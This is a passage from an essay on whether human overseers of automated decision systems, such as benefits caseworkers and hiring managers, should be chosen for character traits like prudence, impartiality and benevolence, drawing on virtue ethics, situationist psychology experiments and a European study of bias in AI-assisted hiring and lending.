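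An overseer needs only the modest kind of expertise. The cleaner has to accept the caseworker's decision because the law gives the caseworker the power to make it, not because the caseworker has deeper moral insight. Archard's concern about democracy still partly applies, since the hardship clause leaves a moral question to an unelected official. Written reasons and a right of appeal allow others to correct the official's answer.

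### Certifying judgement when reasonable people disagree

An agency that wants to certify its overseers' judgement needs some idea of what a correct decision is. Solum's own theory helps little, because it defines a lawful decision as the one a virtuous judge would characteristically make. The agency would have to know who was virtuous before it could assess anyone's decisions. Solum contrasts this with instrumental theories, which start with independent criteria for good decisions and derive from them the qualities a judge needs. A deployer has to start from such criteria, at least where they are available.

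*Virtue Jurisprudence* (Solum, 2003) argues that a virtue-centred theory can best explain how judges may disagree and still both decide lawfully. Two prudent caseworkers could similarly disagree about whether a loss of €500, with no threat of eviction, is disproportionate to the purpose of the income limit. The hit rate and false override rate can't establish which caseworker is better, because calculating either rate requires knowing which outputs are wrong.

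Scoring candidates against the majority view would make this worse. Suppose an agency tests them on 100 past files, and experienced reviewers agree on 70 of the files but are divided over the other 30.

| Candidate | Agreed files decided correctly | Divided files decided with the majority | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 85 |
| B | 55 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 85 |

Candidate B has made 15 clear mistakes and Candidate A none, but they receive the same score. The agency should therefore mark the outcome only on the agreed files. On the divided files, it could ask whether the candidate found the relevant facts, identified the purpose of the rule, answered the best opposing argument and stayed within the caseworker's powers. Situational judgement tests, which ask how someone would respond to a scenario at work, need the same distinction, and so do credentials for hospital ethics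 consultants.

Marking candidates on their reasons favours those who write well. Aristotle advised attending to the opinions of experienced people even when they cannot prove them, because experience has taught them to see correctly. *Rethinking Moral Expertise* (Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley, 2014) also bases its account of expertise on tacit knowledge, which people have without being able to state it fully. An agency could partly allow for such knowledge by watching candidates handle live cases. But applicants are entitled to reasons, so an overseer who can never explain a decision is unsuitable, even if their instincts are good.

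A certificate also does not help an applicant whose result depends on which prudent reviewer opens the file. If the same disputed question keeps coming up, the agency should settle it in published guidance. This gives its overseers less discretion, but Solum's argument for a public answer to disagreements about fairness supports it.

### Moral exercises for overseers

Even if an agency could recognise good judgement, it would still need to know whether to recruit for it or teach it. In *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) tried teaching it through moral exercises. These are structured discussions of a concrete AI system, meant to develop participants' moral judgement without telling them what is right. The method borrows from early monastic communities, which reached decisions through reflection and attentive listening.

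Crafa and Scantamburlo ran three pilot studies in 2024.

| Group | Participants | Length | AI system under discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of a digital services company in Milan | 13 | 4 hours | The company's own assistant for searching internal documents |
| Researchers and professionals at an AI ethics workshop in Germany | 20 | 90 minutes | A fictional university's AI tutor |
| Students at a German university | 15 | 90 minutes | A tutoring chatbot that also offers career advice and emotional support |

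Participants first worked alone, writing down their thoughts and choosing one recommendation for reducing the system's risks. Sitting in a circle, each read these aloud without comment while the others took notes. Each person then picked someone else's recommendation. In Milan, small groups then drew up a shortlist, with instructions to look for isolated points that the majority might miss.

The exercise gives practice in noticing and setting priorities, which are parts of prudence. The Milan group named risks that a technical review might not cover, such as employees talking to each other less. One student would have put sustainability first if working alone, but the group concentrated on concerns such as data privacy. That may show people learning from each other or giving way to the majority.

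The researchers at the workshop often relied on stock phrases such as "human in the loop". Crafa and Scantamburlo suspect that they were less engaged because the fictional tutor did not affect them personally. If so, benefits caseworkers should practise on benefit files rather than general AI dilemmas.

The Milan participants gave the exercise an average of 4.2 out of 5 for stimulating ethical reflection and 4.8 for usefulness. They all gave the top score to the statement that practising one's moral abilities is useful in their profession. The company used a report of the results when it developed the assistant further. The ratings are an encouraging sign that people will take part willingly, but they don't measure whether participants judge any better afterwards.

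Crafa and Scantamburlo moderated the sessions themselves and did not test participants' judgement before and after. They concede that the effect on people is hard to measure. Some participants asked what guaranteed that the recommendations were morally correct. Crafa and Scantamburlo answer that moral decisions can hardly be sorted into correct and incorrect, although the quality of the process can be described. This answer is too sweeping for oversight, where some refusals are clearly wrong. Each group also had only one session, although by their own account of virtue, exercises must be regular to have a real effect.

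### Training in AI ethics

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, October 2026) sets out a more detailed training framework. Trainees learn to identify ethical problems, connect them to standard requirements such as privacy or human oversight, choose practical measures, and reason about conflicts between requirements. They use a checklist of questions and a catalogue of possible measures. In the main exercises they may choose at most eight measures, so they have to set priorities.

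One exercise concerns a self-driving taxi service with remote operators, who are effectively overseers. In one scene, a taxi blocks an ambulance outside a hospital, and an operator takes two minutes to move it. In another, a taxi drives away from an airport with a passenger's suitcase, which contains medication, stuck in the boot. The operator can see the taxi leaving but does not send it back, because the area is heavily regulated. The company classes the suitcase as lost property, and the passenger recovers it two days later. Trainees have to improve the design of the service, but the same scenes could be used to discuss what a prudent operator would have done, and how fast.

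Prégent and Grinbaum tried the framework in eleven sessions with 432 participants, 250 of them engineering students in a single session. The others included ethics reviewers, AI engineers and policymakers. Beginners tended to jump to extreme conclusions, such as that a system with any risk of bias should not exist. Prégent and Grinbaum advise trainers to ask these beginners what would change their minds.

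People's professions also affected what they noticed. Lawyers quickly raised privacy and discrimination, while many engineers began with technical robustness. Some groups reached agreement by comparing their reasoning and others did not, and Prégent and Grinbaum tell trainers to be comfortable with that. These differences give an agency a reason to have people from different professions discuss difficult files together during training. But the agency can't leave every disagreement unresolved, because the cleaner needs an answer before the rent is due.

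In the sessions, Prégent and Grinbaum tested whether the materials were usable but did not measure what participants learned. Most of the exercises concern the design or approval of a whole system, while a caseworker has to decide about one person. A more informative trial would train half of an agency's caseworkers, give all of them files like the cleaner's and the technician's, and compare which refusals each group overrode.

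## Impartiality and benevolence: whose interests should count

A caseworker may decide the cleaner's case with great care and then rush through the file of someone they dislike. Prudence concerns how well a person judges, not whose interests they take seriously. Levitina's list covers the latter with impartiality and benevolence. Impartiality means not letting who gains or loses affect a decision, except for reasons that are legitimate in that decision. Benevolence means caring about the good of the people a decision affects. An overseer who has both may still find that kindness to one applicant is unfair to another, or that the employer wants something that would harm all the applicants.

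### Impartial between whom, and in what

In the encyclopedia entry *Impartiality* (Gert, 2005), the moral philosopher Bernard Gert argued that calling someone impartial makes no sense without specifying a group and a respect. He defined a person as impartial in respect R with regard to group G if and only if their actions in that respect are not influenced by which members of G gain or lose. For example, a teacher may be impartial between students when marking exams but favour boys when choosing who may speak in class.

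For a caseworker, the group to be treated impartially might be all the applicants in the queue. Impartiality applies to signing decisions, and also to choosing which files to open, whom to phone and how long to wait for a missing payslip. A caseworker could decide every opened file on the evidence and still open mainly the files of people with familiar surnames.

Whether someone is impartial also depends on which group is being considered. Gert describes two baseball umpires, one who likes high-scoring games and another who likes low-scoring ones. In borderline cases, the first favours the batters and the second favours the pitchers, but both treat the two teams alike. A caseworker who resolves every doubt against the applicant is likewise impartial between applicants but partial to the agency. This caseworker could meet a standard that only required overseers to "be impartial".

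Gert's definition is also purely formal, so a procedure can be impartial and still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), revised in September 2026, gives the example of a parent who has promised an heirloom to one son but tosses a coin to decide which son inherits it. A caseworker who overrode one in ten refusals by lottery would be just as impartial, but would ignore who is entitled to the grant.

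An overseer therefore needs a definition that refers to reasons. In the encyclopedia's summary, the philosopher Brad Hooker holds that people fail to apply a rule impartially if they are sometimes guided by partiality that conflicts with the rule's pivotal distinctions. For the rent benefit, income is pivotal and surnames are irrelevant. John Stuart Mill similarly defined impartiality as being influenced only by the considerations that should influence the case. According to the encyclopedia, this definition is circular because Mill does not say which considerations those are. This is less of a problem for a caseworker, because benefit law specifies most of the relevant considerations.

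Applying a rule impartially does not make the rule fair. If a scoring rule deducts points for Italian nationality, a caseworker could apply it to everyone alike, without favouring anybody they know. The overseer also has to ask whether the law allows the distinction. A monitor who compares refusal rates by nationality pays attention to who loses, but stays impartial if they would react the same way whichever nationality was refused more often.

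### Prejudice, conflicts of interest, inconsistency and pressure

Both prejudice and conflicts of interest can undermine impartiality, though people often describe it simply as freedom from prejudice. A caseworker who assumes that foreigners lie about their income is prejudiced, even if the caseworker gains nothing by it and sincerely considers the assumption realistic. An unprejudiced caseworker can still have a conflict of interest, for example if their brother is an applicant's landlord and will receive the rent if the benefit is granted. The caseworker might still decide correctly, but neither the agency nor other applicants could be sure of it. A colleague can take over that one file, but a prejudiced caseworker would bring the same prejudice to every file.

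Gert thought many philosophers were wrong to equate impartiality with treating like cases alike. He imagined an umpire who feels unappreciated and changes the strike zone (the area in which a pitch counts against the batter) every three innings, without caring which team this helps. The umpire is inconsistent and bad at his job, but he is impartial between the teams.

A caseworker who is generous at nine in the morning and strict by four in the afternoon treats applicants inconsistently. An applicant refused at four has good reason to complain, though not of favouritism. Clearer guidance or shorter shifts might solve the problem, but would do little about prejudice. Inconsistency can also harm a particular group by accident, for example if the office always handles one district's applications in the afternoon.

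A caseworker with no prejudices and no personal stake may still consistently refuse doubtful cases because the manager wants fewer approvals. This caseworker lacks independence from the employer, meaning the freedom to decide a case against the employer's wishes where the law requires it. An employee can have that freedom only to a degree.

Outsiders are more independent but often have less power. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS reports that Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the algorithm was applied, and that Ofqual responded to the Royal Statistical Society's offer to help review it with non-disclosure agreements.

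### When sympathy decides

Two people apply for the rent benefit after an early payday like the cleaner's, and both face eviction. One describes this in a moving letter, while the other ticks a box on the form. If the caseworker uses the hardship clause only for the letter writer, they act kindly towards someone in need but treat like cases differently. The applicant who loses out may be ashamed to ask for help or may write the language badly.

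Gert thought nobody could help the needy impartially, because nobody can relieve everyone's pain and people who help have to choose whom to help. He concluded that morality requires impartiality only about breaking moral rules, such as those against killing or deceiving, and not when people act on ideals such as charity. A donor may therefore favour whoever moves them, but the caseworker distributes public money to which applicants have legal claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, common-sense morality requires impartiality mainly in specific roles, such as those of judges, umpires and representatives of public institutions.

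Benevolence could itself be impartial. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that one person's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". A caseworker with this attitude would not favor someone for writing a good letter.

But a caseworker who simply did the most good might still break the rules. The technician who earns €1,800 a month and faces eviction would benefit greatly from €400, at little cost to the state, so this caseworker would approve the application and many others like it. Hooker distinguishes three things that the caseworker confuses: applying rules impartially, using impartial benevolence as a direct guide to action, and assessing the rules themselves from an impartial standpoint. Parliament can weigh everyone's good when it sets the income limit, but the caseworker's task is to apply that limit and its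 exception.

### Care in examining each case

A defender of Levitina's list could reply that benevolence should govern how carefully an overseer examines each case, not who wins. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), a legal analysis of oversight under the AI Act, gives this some support by arguing that empathy helps people understand circumstances missing from a system's data. In one example, a teacher talks to a student who keeps doing badly and finds out that the student has a learning disability or has to look after siblings. The teacher can then offer a later deadline or a different form of assessment.

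Empathy leads the teacher to ask, and the student's answer reveals a disability. That disability justifies the help, so any other student with the same disability has the same claim to it. But if the teacher talks only to likeable students, the others will never get the chance to explain.

The same thing can happen at the benefits agency. Suppose the system has wrongly refused 100 applicants because it counted a loan as income, and 40 of them have written moving letters. The caseworker has time for 54 phone calls and learns about the loan on each call, which leads to a correct approval. Touched by the letters, the caseworker phones 36 of the 40 writers.

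| Applicants | Phoned and approved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 40 with a letter | 36 | 90% |
| 60 without a letter | 18 | 30% |
| All 100 | 54 | 54% |

A colleague who chose the files by lottery would also have a hit rate of 54%, but would reach, on average, 54% of each group. The first caseworker used sympathy only to choose which files to open and decided each of those on the evidence, yet a letter still tripled an applicant's chance of success. The reply to the objection therefore works only if the caseworker examines all files with equal care, or gives extra care for a reason that applies to anyone. The risk of losing a home is such a reason, and the agency could ask every applicant about it on the form instead of relying on letters.

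An overseer needs some motive to examine the cases, as well as impartiality. A caseworker who confirms all 100 refusals without phoning anyone can still be perfectly impartial between the applicants. Philosophers have met a similar difficulty in trying to define morality through an ideal observer. Roderick Firth described an observer with no particular interests or emotions, and critics doubted that anyone should trust the moral judgement of someone so indifferent.

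Benevolence can motivate an overseer to examine the case, but so can integrity, since examining it is a duty of the role. Fitting intentions already include due regard for everyone affected. Benevolence may add curiosity about people's circumstances. For example, a concerned caseworker may wonder why a woman with no income suddenly received R1,000, even if a dutiful one would check only what the procedure lists. None of the experiments described so far compared benevolence with integrity, so this is a plausible guess.

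An agency could reasonably replace the separate criterion of benevolence with a requirement to care equally for each applicant. This would keep the useful part of benevolence without letting overseers reward people who are good at arousing sympathy.

### What EU courts expect of human review

Corrêa and colleagues also argue from two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that human review is a source of fairness. One concerned the automated analysis of airline passengers' records, which police use to look for suspected criminals. The court required member states to give the officers who review individual matches "clear and precise rules capable of providing guidance and support", so that they respect privacy, data protection and non-discrimination. Corrêa and colleagues read the other, the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, as requiring human involvement to be significant and able to influence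 the outcome, so that the process remains fair.

They also review literature from several disciplines and identify three ways a human might make decisions fairer. The human can correct a system's bias, answer for the result in a way that software cannot, and bring empathy to the case. They find that the AI Act only partly supports these aims. For example, providers choose most of the technical safeguards without knowing the setting in which a deployer will use the system, and the Act does not expressly require providers and deployers to cooperate before use begins.

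The rulings set out what the law expects of human review, but they are not evidence that reviewers meet that standard. The passenger-records ruling gives a reason to doubt that they do, since the court wanted rules to guide the officers and did not rely on their sense of fairness alone.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

In the study of hiring and lending that the EDPS cites, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested the expectation that people correct a system's bias (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). It first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as applicants. As a stand-in for a job, each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. As a stand-in for a loan, each decided how much they would repay if a lender gave them 100 points that grew to 300.

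The researchers then trained AI systems on the results to predict which applicants would do well. The "generic" systems used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. They favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" systems left out gender and nationality, which lowered their accuracy from just over 91% to 84.5%. This is a narrow sense of fairness, because the remaining characteristics may correlate with gender and nationality. Experts at a later workshop questioned whether excluding sensitive attributes guarantees a fair result.

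In summer 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked without AI, a third with a fair system and a third with a generic one. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had, and warned users of the generic systems that relying on them could lead to discrimination. Participants earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

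Before choosing, participants stated which characteristics mattered to them. Only 17% called gender irrelevant, and only 10% called nationality irrelevant. Participants who worked without AI tended to favour women and Germans, although the lenders among them showed neither preference.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, reports that the disadvantage for men disappeared with the fair system but became a disadvantage for women with the generic one, which also disadvantaged Italian applicants. According to the fuller report, the gender reversal was clearest among male participants.

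Participants did not follow either system closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two levels higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one. Automation bias in its usual form therefore cannot explain the result, but even weak influence was enough to shift the overall pattern of choices.

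The results on nationality show that participants adopted bias from the generic system and kept their own bias when using the fair one. Without AI, Italian participants did not disadvantage Italian applicants. The generic system moved them toward doing so, and affected them more than it affected German participants. The Germans already disadvantaged Italians when working without AI, and the fair system did not change this.

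Gaudeul and colleagues also tested the worry that an accurate, fair system could help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely. For example, a manager might prefer to hire a man unless a woman's work would score at least 2 points higher. If her work would score 7 and his 6, an accurate system would reveal the 1-point gap, and the manager would hire the man. Without the system, the manager might misjudge the scores as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. In the experiment, however, participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without AI.

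### Personal bias and loyalty to an employer

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary of the study, reports that professionals "often prioritised company interests over fairness". This finding comes from interviews with 13 volunteers from among the 1,411 participants, and seven of the 13 also joined follow-up workshops.

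The experiment shows personal bias and the influence of the systems. It could not have tested loyalty to a company, because participants worked for their own reward, with no manager or company policy to follow. In a survey question after the choices, the full sample put fairness slightly ahead of efficiency, averaging 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 4 where 2.5 meant equal weight. These answers did not predict how participants had used the AI, so they are weak evidence of what the same people would do at work.

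In one interview, a finance professional who was shown a system's reasoning asked whether they were taking the candidate's perspective or the bank's, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Other interviewees said they would follow company policy even when they could see that a recommendation favoured certain people. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that overseers go along with discrimination by AI if it fulfils their organisation's norms and objectives. They link this to the experiment, in which people followed the generic system as often as the fair one. But the participants in the experiment had no organisation to be loyal to, so the result cannot confirm this explanation.

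Loyalty to an employer can sometimes support fairness. An Italian human resources professional told the interviewers that attention to non-discrimination had become more or less an obligation in recruitment. If a company enforces that obligation, a loyal employee will follow it despite any personal prejudice. But an obedient employee may also discriminate if the company wants it, even without being prejudiced. Screening overseers for prejudice would therefore help only where their own attitudes drive their decisions. Where they follow the employer's wishes, the employer has to change its instructions or give overseers enough independence to resist them.

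Both problems can occur at once, and an agency may not be able to distinguish them by looking only at an override. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that deployers tell overseers when and how to override, have them record their reasons, and review overrides for patterns that favour certain groups. Comparing decisions on cases that differ only in a characteristic such as nationality could help reveal personal bias.

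### The hiring manager as overseer

A hiring manager often uses a system to find the best candidates and is also supposed to notice if it treats candidates unfairly. This is a role conflict, in which one person has two legitimate tasks that call for different conduct. A colleague can resolve a conflict of interest, such as a nephew among the applicants, by taking over that applicant's file, but can't resolve a role conflict this way because it arises every time the manager uses the system.

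The experiment gives an idea of the losses the conflict can cause. Lenders wanted high repayments and recruiters wanted many correct sums, so the table compares what the applicants they chose delivered with what the system's recommended applicants would have delivered.

| Task and system | Chosen applicants | Recommended applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Lending, no AI | 109.1 points | – |
| Lending, fair | 107.2 points | 114.9 points |
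| Lending, generic | 109.8 points | 119.8 points |
| Hiring, no AI | 59.1 sums | – |
| Hiring, fair | 59.9 sums | 61.2 sums |
| Hiring, generic | 59.9 sums | 64.8 sums |

A recruiter who always followed the generic system would have gained 3.6 more correct sums than one who always followed the fair system (64.8 versus 61.2). At four points per sum, that is 14.4 points, or about 62 cents. The systems had learned from these same applicants, so the figures may overstate how well either would do with new ones. Still, even an unprejudiced manager whose bonus depends on performance has a reason to tolerate a system that uses gender and nationality.

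The manager also learns about only one kind of mistake. If a system shortlists 10 of 100 candidates and the manager hires one who performs badly, the team will notice. If the system wrongly rejects an excellent candidate, that person works elsewhere and the manager never learns of the mistake. Gaudeul and colleagues point out that decision-makers get no feedback on what would have happened if they had decided differently. The manager in the ICO's case study, who merely glanced at the candidates marked red, had little reason to expect trouble from doing so.

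Asking this manager to be impartial does not resolve the conflict. They can be impartial between candidates, but nobody expects them to be impartial between the candidates and the company, which employs them to find staff who will serve it well. The law limits how far they may pursue that aim, and the overseer must enforce the limit. A person of great integrity might manage both tasks, but they would have to work against their own targets and with little information about the people the system rejected.

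A company could instead give the second task to someone whose pay does not depend on filling vacancies, and have that person read a sample of rejected applications before seeing the system's ratings. It could also rotate overseers or have several people decide together. The separate overseer would still be an employee, and Corrêa and colleagues call appointed overseers "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain", because the AI Act does not require proper oversight of the organisation around them. An overseer who found that the system rejects qualified women might still depend on the hiring department's managers to stop using it.

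## Whether character should be a criterion at all

A deployer that accepts these accounts of integrity, prudence and impartiality still needs a reason to select overseers for them. Levitina leaves most of the reasoning unstated. The argument needs four premises:

1. Overseers with enough skill and information can still fail because they lack the right intentions.
2. Lasting character helps to produce those intentions.
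3. Deployers can identify character well enough to select people for it.
4. Selecting people for character does more good than the alternatives.

Identifying character is a measurement problem. It makes sense to examine the other three premises first, generously assuming that a deployer has a reliable test for character. If those premises fail, the test would be useless.

### Overseers who could act but do not

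In their 2026 framework, Gaube and colleagues divide an overseer's capability to intervene into five parts: authority, relevant skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation, and coordination with any other overseers. Willingness covers tolerance for risk and a sense of responsibility. A caseworker may lack it because they think mistakes are the appeals office's problem, or because they fear trouble if an auditor later disagrees, and another course on the income model would not change either attitude.

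Gaube and colleagues also offer deployers a template with separate entries for overseers' competencies, authority, responsibilities and intentions. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but only to see whether it helped people plan oversight. They did not measure anyone's willingness, so their framework can classify a failure of willingness but is not evidence that such failures occur. Real cases do provide that evidence. Senior officials behind Robodebt withheld legal advice, and some professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre said they would follow company policy even when they could see whom it favoured.

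It is much harder to say how often intentions are the problem. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions presumably wanted to get the diagnosis right. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) concludes that people cannot reliably do what oversight policies require, mainly because they defer too readily to automated systems and are bad at judging when a prediction is wrong.

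Green reviews evidence that American judges have often overridden algorithmic recommendations to release defendants before trial, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. These judges had ample authority and did not defer to the algorithm, but the overrides alone do not show whether they were prejudiced, afraid of the blame if a released defendant committed a crime, or sincerely convinced that the score was too low.

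How much a character criterion could achieve depends on the share of oversight failures that come from poor character. Suppose an agency's overseers miss 200 wrongful refusals a year, 160 because the decisive fact was missing or they failed to notice it, and 40 because they did not care enough to act. Even a perfect character test could prevent only the 40. Skilled and informed overseers clearly can fail because they lack the right intentions, but nobody has established whether this explains closer to 40 of every 200 failures or closer to 4.

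### The experiments on obedience and haste

Character can help only if it is lasting and affects what people do at work. Situationists doubt this because they think people's circumstances explain their conduct much better than their traits do. They rely heavily on two experiments.

Stanley Milgram described the first in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963). Forty men in New Haven believed they were helping with research on learning. An experimenter told them to give another man an electric shock for each wrong answer and to raise the voltage each time, from 15 to 450 volts. The other man was an accomplice and received no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards he stopped answering. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter told him that the experiment required him to continue. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, and 26 of the 40 (65%) continued to 450. Yale students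 whom Milgram asked beforehand had predicted that at most 3% would.

Milgram then varied the circumstances, and reported the results together in *Obedience to Authority* (1974).

| Situation | Participants who continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in another room, pounding on the wall | 65% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | About 20% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 10% |
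| Someone else presses the switch and the participant does a minor task | 92.5% |

The last situation most resembles oversight of an automated system, because the caseworker only confirms a refusal that the system has prepared. In the telephone version, which also has a parallel in offices, some participants assured the experimenter that they were raising the voltage while they kept pressing the lowest switch.

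John Darley and Daniel Batson studied haste in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973). They asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Some students believed they had time to spare, some that they were just on time, and some that they were late.

| Hurry | Students who offered help | Share |
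|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| Medium | 10 of 22 | 45% |
| High | 1 of 10 | 10% |

About half of the students were going to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps an injured stranger whom two religious men have passed by. These students helped more often than those who were going to speak about jobs for graduates (53% against 29%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Darley and Batson thought many of the hurried students felt torn, because the experimenter was relying on them to arrive. A caseworker with 120 files to clear is in a similar position, because making a phone call that an applicant needs means letting down a manager who is waiting for the numbers.

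### What Harman and Doris concluded

Gilbert Harman drew the most radical conclusion in *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology* (1999), arguing that there may be no character traits of the kind people ordinarily believe in. People readily explain conduct by character and overlook the situation, a habit psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. An observer who saw one of Milgram's participants reach 450 volts would probably call him cruel, although most ordinary men in his place did the same. If Harman is right, an agency that replaces a careless reviewer with a conscientious one without changing the job will soon find the new reviewer careless too.

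John Doris defended a narrower claim in *Lack of Character* (2002). He denied that many people have global traits, such as honesty in every kind of situation, but accepted local traits, which are stable within a narrow range of situations. Some of his evidence came from 1920s research in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to lie, cheat and steal. A child who cheated on one kind of test was only slightly more likely to cheat on another, with an average correlation of about 0.23.

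Doris's position leaves some room for a character standard. An agency needs a caseworker who checks doubtful deposits even when the queue is long, and that could be a local trait, one a person can have without being honest in marriage or at cards. If so, a record of careful work on similar files could be very useful in assessing a candidate, while a reference about general good character would be of little use.

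The two experiments also leave much room for individual differences. A third of Milgram's original participants refused to finish, in the same room and under the same orders as the rest. Each man took part only once, so the results cannot show whether those who refused would have refused again. Some participants later said they had doubted that the shocks were real, which makes their obedience less disturbing. In the seminary experiment, the striking 10% was one student in a group of ten.

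In *Behavior as a Function of the Situation* (1983), David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of several famous experiments into correlations so that the effects of situations could be compared with those of traits. The effect of hurry on the seminarians was 0.39, and two effects in Milgram's experiments were 0.36 and 0.42. Critics of personality research had often dismissed traits because they rarely predicted behaviour with a correlation above 0.3 or 0.4. By that measure, the situations in these experiments were no more powerful than traits, which makes it hard to argue that circumstances decide how people act and that character barely matters.

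### Rare virtue and reasoning

Many defenders of virtue reply that the experiments tested the wrong thing. Aristotle thought few people achieve full virtue, so a study in which most people behave badly is no evidence against it. Rachana Kamtekar added, in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004), that ancient philosophers understood character as the way a person reasons about what to do. A virtuous person may therefore act differently in two situations that look alike to an experimenter. A student who hurried to keep a promise to someone waiting might have had a reason, even if it was not good enough.

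This reply defends the idea of virtue but makes virtue hard to recruit for. A national benefits agency may need thousands of overseers. If one candidate in a hundred has the virtue the standard demands, the agency will either leave most posts empty or weaken the standard until it no longer requires virtue. The emphasis on reasoning is more useful because it gives the agency something to teach. It can discuss with caseworkers what they would do if a manager told them to stop phoning applicants, so that they don't first have to think it through under pressure.

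### Averages across many files

William Fleeson offered a different reply in *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001). He asked people to report several times a day, for two to three weeks, how they were behaving at that moment. The same person could be talkative or quiet, careful or careless, from one hour to the next. But each person's average hardly changed, and the averages from two halves of the reports correlated at close to 0.9. On Fleeson's account, a trait is a person's usual distribution of behaviour, and it predicts a single act poorly.

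A standard formula from psychological testing shows why both findings can be true. If single acts correlate at *r*, a person's average over *n* acts should correlate with their average over another *n* similar acts at

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Take the schoolchildren's 0.23 and compare averages of ten acts:

(10 × 0.23) / (1 + 9 × 0.23) = 2.3 / 3.07 ≈ 0.75

With 100 acts, the figure rises to about 0.97. An overseer may review more than 100 files in a week. Differences in diligence too small to notice in any one file could therefore reliably distinguish caseworkers over a month and affect many applicants over a year.

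The same averaging is little help in predicting responses to rare events, such as an order to conceal legal advice, which most overseers will face once in a career, if ever. A trait that predicts how many doubtful deposits a caseworker checks in a year is much less useful for predicting whether they will defy a superior on a single occasion. Fleeson's participants also described their own behaviour, mostly traits like how talkative or organised they were. These results therefore do not establish that averages of honesty or courage are equally stable, though they may be.

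Not every admired trait helps, either. For *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm*, Laurent Bègue and colleagues (2015) contacted 66 people who had taken part in a version of Milgram's experiment staged as a television game show. Those who scored higher on conscientiousness and agreeableness had tended to give stronger shocks. The sample was small, and the researchers measured personality eight months after the show. Still, an agency that chose overseers for being orderly and pleasant might end up with people who find it especially hard to refuse an instruction.

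### Mixed traits

Christian Miller's view in *Character and Moral Psychology* (2014) lies between Aristotle's and Harman's. Miller thinks that most people have stable traits, but that these are mostly mixed rather than virtues or vices. A typical person may be disposed to cheat a little when nobody can find out, but also to stop before cheating makes them feel dishonest. They may help a stranger when guilt or a good mood prompts them, but walk past when they fear embarrassment.

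A caseworker with mixed traits might never invent a phone call but might record a ten-second glance as a "review". Whether they do may depend on the wording of the form, what colleagues do, and whether anyone asks. This fits Milgram's results well, since most participants gave the shocks in one situation and refused in another. Simple remedies might therefore help, such as asking the caseworker to write down which document they checked. Deployers should test such remedies before relying on them. In one well-known experiment, people cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, but a large 2018 replication across many laboratories found no such effect.

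If Miller is right, requiring virtue would exclude almost everyone, and barring vice would exclude very few. Most candidates would fall in between, and their conduct would depend a good deal on the office they joined. The claim that lasting character helps to produce fitting intentions therefore holds in a moderate form. Character makes a real difference to an overseer's usual conduct over many files, a smaller one to any single act, and perhaps very little when a person in authority is present and insistent.

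### Designing for knaves

Even if character affects conduct, an agency might do better to design the job so that it depends less on character. David Hume gave the classic statement of this approach in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), where he endorsed the maxim that, in designing a government, "every man ought to be supposed a knave" who pursues only his private interest. Institutions should then make it in such a person's interest to serve the public.

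Hume held that in politics we should presume everyone a knave, though he found it strange that a maxim could be true in politics and false in fact. He explained that people are usually more honest in private than in public life, because honour restrains them less when they act in a group and their own party will approve of whatever serves it. The same may happen to a caseworker who would never cheat a neighbour but works among colleagues who admire closing cases quickly.

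Philip Pettit objected in *Republicanism* (1997) that rules designed for the worst people can damage the rest. Conscientious officials who face heavy sanctions see that others regard them as suspects. They can also start to think about penalties instead of duty, and so do only what somebody checks. Staff may protect one another from inspectors, and the job may attract people who care mainly about rewards and penalties.

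*A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, supports part of this worry. They studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals roughly doubled, and did not fall again after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have started seeing lateness as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the staff. Officials may respond differently from parents, and a heavy fine might have worked. But an agency that deducted €5 from a caseworker's pay for each careless refusal could teach its staff to see carelessness as something they can pay for.

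Pettit's remedy was to screen first, by choosing suitable people and giving them suitable options. An institution should then add sanctions that willing staff can accept as fair, and reserve severe penalties for the occasional knave. This gives the character criterion some support, but Pettit wanted screening to make heavy policing less necessary, not to replace checks.

### Laux's six principles

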